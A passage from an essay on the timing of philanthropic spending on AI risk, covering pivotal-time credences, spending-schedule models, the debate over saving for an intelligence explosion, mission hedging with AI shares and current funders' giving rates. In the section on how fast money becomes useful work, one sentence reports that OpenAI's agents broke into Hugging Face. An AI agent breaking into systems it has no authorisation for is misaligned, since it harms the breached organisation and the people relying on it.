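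The present could also be pivotal even if AI arrives late. Ord suggests that American restrictions on chip exports may have pushed China to build its own chip industry, which could put China ahead by 2035. If the country that leads then determines the long-term future, the decision to restrict exports may already have been the decisive one.

To use a forecast in the wager, the altruist therefore needs a second estimate, the chance that the present is pivotal if AI arrives early. Suppose she thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and, if it does, a 20% chance of making the present pivotal. If AI does not arrive early, she puts the chance of a pivotal present at 1%. Her overall credence is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 6.7%, enough to justify acting urgently if a missed hinge is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If she lowers the 20% to 2%, her overall credence falls to 1.3%, which is too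 low, even though her AI timelines are the same.

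## Spending on AI risk now or saving for later

An altruist who thinks AI will probably determine the long-term future still has to decide when to spend her money. If she expects the critical years to come in two or three decades, it may be best to invest it until they are close. Someone who thinks the pivotal time is centuries away may still want to spend now on people and institutions that will help others prepare for it.

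In 2020, after hearing several people say they were saving because they found the case for patience persuasive, Cotton-Barratt argued that most of what longtermists call spending is investment. They pay for research, training, books and recruitment, and hope to get back more money, more people and wider sympathy for their ideas. He thought longtermism's resources had grown far faster than the stock market over the previous twenty years. He guessed that in 2070, money left in financial investments since 2020 would account for only a small part of longtermists' influence.

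He therefore leaned towards giving now whether or not the next few decades are pivotal, though he wasn't confident in this conclusion. He was slightly more sympathetic to people saving if they expect a pivotal time soon, which is the reverse of the usual assumption. They may need cash at short notice, and slow investments in people can produce returns too late. Suppose a programme to reduce corruption brings in ten times its cost after 20 years, while shares growing at 5% a year become worth 2.7 times as much. The programme is much better if the pivotal time is 50 years away. But if it is ten years away, the shares will have grown by about 60% by then and the programme will have returned nothing.

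Trammell added that someone who expects the crucial years to begin in 2050 may think the present is a poor time to spend, and so might save most of her money rather than only an emergency reserve. Another commenter pointed out that high returns on recruitment, like those that poor households earn on cash gifts, help the donor only if the gains stay with people who share her aims. Cotton-Barratt agreed, and added that those people must also use the resources as wisely as she would have. He thought this might be a narrow target but was unsure how narrow.

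### A spending schedule from 2022

The date when AI arrives may be a deadline for a funder who wants to make it safe. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, worked out how quickly such a funder should spend if she doesn't know the date. They imagined that she controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion, and wants the highest possible chance that AGI goes well. Each year she can pay for research or for influence over the companies building AI, and she invests the rest. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, including these:

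| Input | Their guess |
|---|---|
| Growth of unspent money | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% within ten years |
| Effect of doubling yearly research spending | 1.23 times as much new research |
| Effect of doubling yearly spending on influence | 1.15 times as much new influence |
| Decay of research | 3% a year |
| Decay of influence | Half gone in 2.8 years |
| Cost of influence | Rises to 50 times its 2015 level |
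| Discount for other dangers | 2% a year |

Cook made the guesses himself, after spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Research and influence together determine how prepared people are, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. More work therefore achieves a lot in the middle of the curve, but little when people are far from ready or success is nearly certain.

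The next table shows the average share of the fund she should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Elsewhere they put the lowest figure at about 6.5%. Actual spending at the time was at most 3% a year, so they concluded that funders should probably spend faster. The benefit depended on the date. Compared with spending 4% a year, the best schedule was 39% better in the medium case with a median date of 2030, but less than 2% better in the hard case with a median date of 2050.

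The best spending rate generally depended most on when AGI arrives, and the difficulty of the problem could raise or lower it. If AGI is close and the problem is hard, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve before AGI arrives. If AGI is far off, she can let her money grow and reach the steep part later. A poorer funder also does better to save at first, for the same reason. A higher discount rate or more slowly diminishing returns raised the best spending rate. Slower investment growth lowered it, though it stayed above actual spending.

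More surprisingly, expecting a warning shortly before AGI arrives should make her spend faster at the start, not slower. This may be because last-minute money achieves more in the model if she has already built up research and influence.

Cook and Corlouer also found cases in which the funder should prepare for dates she thinks unlikely. In one example her median date is 2050, but she should still spend heavily now because influence will soon decay or become expensive, and research is a poor substitute for it. This is a version of the wager, and they thought it deserved more study because people can prepare for early dates only now. Saving for a late arrival while expecting an early one was rarely worthwhile.

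*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also includes a second model, which is closer to Cotton-Barratt's distinction. In this model the funder has a growing stock of money, skills, people and trust, and can use some of it up on immediate work that soon loses its value. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, she should use up no more than about 3% a year at first. The heaviest use comes after the single most likely year for AGI. A reader of the paper's forum version thought this might show that something was wrong with the model, but the most likely year can come long before the median. On the paper's probability curve, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, the most likely year is 2027, so it is reasonable to save much of the effort for later. The reader also thought a 2% discount rate was too high if it covered only existential risks unrelated to AI.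 A lower rate would favour slower spending.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Cook estimated that the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, more than half of it the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. Late November 2022 saw the addition of a version in which investments could lose value and nearly all the inputs were uncertain. Its best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. The model left out research that other people pay for, which its creators considered its greatest weakness for anyone who expects AGI to arrive late.

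### Whether to stop saving before AI arrives

*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* (May 2026) presents a simpler model, for a donor who wants to give the same amount every year until AI makes her money useless. If AI will arrive in five years, she should give 20% of her starting wealth each year, and if it will arrive in ten, 10%. If she thinks the two dates are equally likely, she averages the plans and gives 15% a year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five if AI hasn't arrived. The logarithmic rule gives a similar answer, 13% and then 7%. Under the model, with a realistic spread of dates and a median seven years away, she gives about 20% in the first year.

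MacAskill thinks money could still be very useful during an intelligence explosion, when AI would rapidly speed up its own development. In a Forethought conversation, he and Davidson argue that donors should hold most of their money until then. Investments might grow tenfold to a hundredfold, and AI workers would let charities expand without finding and training staff. Donors could direct AI researchers to neglected work on biodefence, information security or population ethics, and could find bargains while larger institutions adapted slowly.

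Manifund, a charitable funding platform, replied to MacAskill in August 2026 in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, MacAskill had suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of her philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund thought 30% to 50% was better. That is about 1.5% a year, compared with 9% to 15%.

The paper's main argument for spending now is that other donors' money will grow too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and make up half of all philanthropic funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, other donors with AI shares may be giving a trillion dollars a year, so her $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. If returns are logarithmic and the stakes are the same at both times, her $1 billion would do about 70 times as much good now as her $10 billion would later. But if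 only $10 billion of that trillion went to the work she cared about, her later gift would double the amount spent on it, just as her gift would today. The argument therefore depends on how much of the new money will go to AI risk.

The reply also objects that donors who wait for AI to do the work may be giving up human control. It quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who says that late money will be nearly worthless because people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. His argument leaves out the possibility that the outcome is still uncertain and money is short. A commenter suggested that MacAskill disagrees because he expects very large differences between the futures in which humanity survives. Late money could then do a great deal of good even after people had avoided extinction.

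The practical disagreement is smaller than one would expect from the percentages. MacAskill accepts that there are good opportunities now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year, and says that spending that prepares people to give more effectively later will often be best. Manifund thinks much ordinary giving already does this. Forethought also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because they can give all their money to the best projects available today.

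### Investments that rise with AI

Saving is less risky if the fund's investments would gain value when advanced AI arrives early. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, calls this strategy mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares. If more people smoke, the shares should rise, and the foundation will have more money when more people need help.

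This is useful only if money does more good when the problem is worse. Suppose a $1 million campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit. It will help 10,000 people if there are a million smokers and 20,000 if there are two million, so the foundation should want more money in the second case. If the campaign always helped 10,000 people, the foundation would not have this reason to hold tobacco shares, unless each additional smoker did more harm than the last. The foundation also has to consider the shares' expected return and how they move with the wider market.

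Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within a decade, and that spending a pound does five units of good if AI arrives and one if it doesn't. Ordinary shares double in value either way. AI shares rise sixfold if AI arrives and stay flat if it doesn't, so they also double on average. If returns to spending are constant, each pound invested in ordinary shares does 3.6 units of good on average, and each pound invested in AI shares does 6.8.

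But the money may come too late to help. If only a fraction f of the fund can do any good once AI is close, the ordinary shares are worth 2f + 1.6 and the AI shares 6f + 0.8, so the AI shares are better only if f is above one-fifth.

Mission hedging also changes the break-even calculation. If the donor could usefully spend a tenth of her fund at the last minute, a pound saved in AI shares would give her 60p to spend. If she missed the hinge, she would then lose 40% of what her money could have achieved, compared with 80% if she held ordinary shares. If she could usefully spend a fifth, she would lose nothing by waiting.

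These examples assume that AI shares have the same average return as ordinary ones. One commenter on *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* thought donors could reasonably expect 50% to 100% a year from specialised AI funds. He estimated that AI and related industries were about 3% of the world's capital and might become the vast majority of it, a gain of about thirtyfold. Another commenter replied that good results over three to five years are, if anything, weak evidence of worse results to come, since everyone else has seen them too. The thirtyfold estimate also assumes that today's shareholders will own the new capital, but much of it could belong to companies that don't exist yet.

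Putting everything in one industry also tends to make the money grow more slowly. Suppose AI shares have the same average yearly return as the market but swing twice as much, with a standard deviation of 30% instead of 15%. If the market grows by 5% a year over the long run, the AI shares will typically grow by only about 1.6%, because losses take larger gains to recover from (a 50% loss takes a 100% gain). *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission-hedge AI progress* compares buying more AI shares with borrowing to invest in a diversified portfolio, and finds that the AI shares were usually worse. *When to diversify?* points out that matching investments to a charitable mission can favour either diversification or a concentrated bet, depending on when the money will do the most good.

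A more basic objection is that AI shares may do badly when donors most need money. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that the need is probably greatest if AGI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably crash then. The post also considers the reply that a crash would more likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than expected, which would make safety work less urgent. Either kind of crash could happen, so the donor should judge which is more likely before she treats AI shares as insurance.

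Many other donors are already exposed to the same shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that the AI system Claude estimated 10%, but that person's own guess would have been higher. A donor who wants the field to survive a crash therefore has some reason to hold other investments, even if AI shares would suit her if she were the only donor. Mowshowitz warns that buying AI shares might also speed up the work that worries her. Roth Tran's basic model assumes that it doesn't, though Roth Tran later relaxes this assumption.

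### How fast money can become useful work

In 2022, Cook and Corlouer thought funders had too few people to assess grants and too few good projects that could grow. Four years later, some funders still have too few teams to work on the problems they want solved. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" in *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects.

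Donors can easily spend a lot of money quickly. Manifund notes, for example, that Americans will spend $20 billion on the 2026 elections. Spending money well is harder, because new organisations have to work out what to do and earn the trust of the people they want to influence, and donors need practice too.

Suppose a field can usefully spend $200 million this year and can grow by at most 50% a year. If funders start expanding it now, it could use about $1 billion in the fifth year. If they hold it at $200 million for the first three years, it could use only $450 million in the fifth, however much they have saved. Early grants therefore pay for work now and also increase how much work money can buy later. A funder who expects AI in five years and plans to spend most of her money in the fifth should start paying for the expansion now.

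Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds with a $36 million grant. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A donor who had waited until July could not have built an equally experienced team in time to investigate the break-in.

Some work is slow for other reasons. A commenter on the reply to MacAskill mentions growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Forethought's example is developing an AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time and will matter more if AI arrives late. Plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives early, but work that assumes an early arrival can also build a group of researchers who are useful later.

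AI could remove part of this limit by doing the work of scarce staff, so MacAskill expects large sums to be easier to use later. It will help less with trust, political relationships and experiments that must run for years. A donor can save more of the money meant for work that AI will soon do cheaply, and spend earlier on the rest.

### What funders are doing

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants, say they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they had donated more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year. They still had about $11 billion of their own, $10 billion in their foundation, and more in other charitable accounts. On these figures, they were giving away about 3% of what remained each year across all their causes, and Forbes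 India says their fortune keeps growing.

Tuna says that AI development is speeding up and that institutions may struggle to keep pace. She compares AI with nuclear power, where she thinks thoughtful early regulation could have prevented accidents and the backlash that followed. These reasons to act early don't depend on the wager or on a high credence that the present is pivotal. AI also isn't the main reason for the couple's haste, since the largest share of their giving has gone to global health.

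They also own part of Anthropic, a stake worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. Earlier that year they moved it into a non-profit vehicle to direct any profits to philanthropy and avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. This is not necessarily a hedge against AI risk, because if AI shares do well, some of the gains will pay for mosquito nets. In October 2026, the Against Malaria Foundation announced that Coefficient Giving had promised it some future proceeds from such investments (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

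The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has far more money. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values its stake at about $130 billion. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "A.I. resilience", which includes model safety and preparation for biological threats. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said it would invest at least $1 billion that year. That is far more than the $7.6 million it gave in 2024, but only about 0.8% of its stake, and AI safety will receive just part of it. Taylor says the foundation wants to help society prepare for new challenges. That is a reason to start spending, but it doesn't explain why the foundation chose this rate.

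Other donors have to wait because they can't yet sell their shares. Manifund says many people with wealth in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give but haven't yet. In September 2026, Stan reported that the next wave of AI safety money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two companies listing on the stock market. Anthropic had listed by late November, according to Chen. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) notes that many of the industry's wealthiest founders and investors have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their fortunes. Signatories can fulfill the pledge through their wills, so it doesn't commit them to spending before AI arrives.

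Some people argue for spending now because they expect this money. *We need unhobbled donors*, written before the American midterm elections of 2026, says that a dollar spent in 2026 can achieve things that a dollar spent in 2028 cannot, partly because politicians are now forming their positions on AI. Donors who give before the money arrives can also support projects that will be able to use much larger sums later. This argument depends on high confidence that the opportunities are closing and on a forecast that money will be plentiful later. It would hold even if the present were not pivotal.

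MacAskill's argument for saving also relies on a high credence, in his case that AI will transform the economy soon enough for the investments to pay off. He and Manifund largely agree that the next few years matter, but disagree about which of those years to spend in. The Patient Philanthropy Fund comes closer to saving in case the pivotal time is much later, but it started very small. Of the people discussed here, Cook and Corlouer come closest to using the wager itself, in the cases where their funder prepares for an early date despite expecting a late one. The large funders mostly cite present needs, likely growth and their ability to use money, and their reasons do not depend on low credences.

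### One fund at three credences

Suppose a donor has $100 million for AI risk and has to decide how much of it to spend over the next ten years. She thinks that if the coming decade is not pivotal, there is a 50% chance that a later time will be pivotal and that her savings will still be available then. She also thinks that doubling the money spent on AI risk would do three times as much good at a pivotal time in this decade as at a later pivotal time, because fewer people are working on the problem now.

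If returns are logarithmic, she should divide the money in proportion to probability times stakes. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the coming decade is pivotal, this decade gets a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the later time gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she should spend 0.3/0.75, or 40%, of the money this decade. The table also shows the result if the stakes are equal or ten times as high now.

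| Credence that the next decade is pivotal | Equal stakes | Stakes three times as high now | Stakes ten times as high now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $6 million | $17 million |
| 10% | $18 million | $40 million | $69 million |
| 50% | $67 million | $86 million | $95 million |

At a credence of 50%, she can justify spending most of the fund without the wager. At 1%, she relies on the wager, but in the middle column it justifies spending only $6 million, or about $600,000 a year. If returns were constant and her savings kept their value, she would spend nothing at 1% or 10% in that column, and everything at 50%.

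These amounts assume that nobody else is funding the work. Suppose other donors with the same aims have $900 million and have already committed $350 million of it to this decade. She and they have $1 billion between them. With stakes three times as high now, the best total to spend this decade is $57 million at a credence of 1%, $400 million at 10% and $857 million at 50%. She should therefore save all her money at 1%, spend $50 million at 10%, and spend everything at 50%.

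New wealth could change her decision again. If she expects another $2 billion to reach the field after the decade ends, the best total at 10% rises to $1.2 billion. That is more than everyone has today, so she should spend her whole fund. At 1%, the best total rises to only $171 million. Others have committed more than that, so she should still save.

She also has to decide how fast to spend within the decade. If she is the only funder and her credence is 10%, she could spend her $40 million at a steady $4 million a year. She could instead start at $2 million and raise her annual spending by 15% each year, which comes to about the same total over ten years and gives new organisations time to grow. But she would then have spent only about $13 million by the end of the fifth year, instead of $20 million, so the slower start suits her only if she expects AI to arrive late in the decade.
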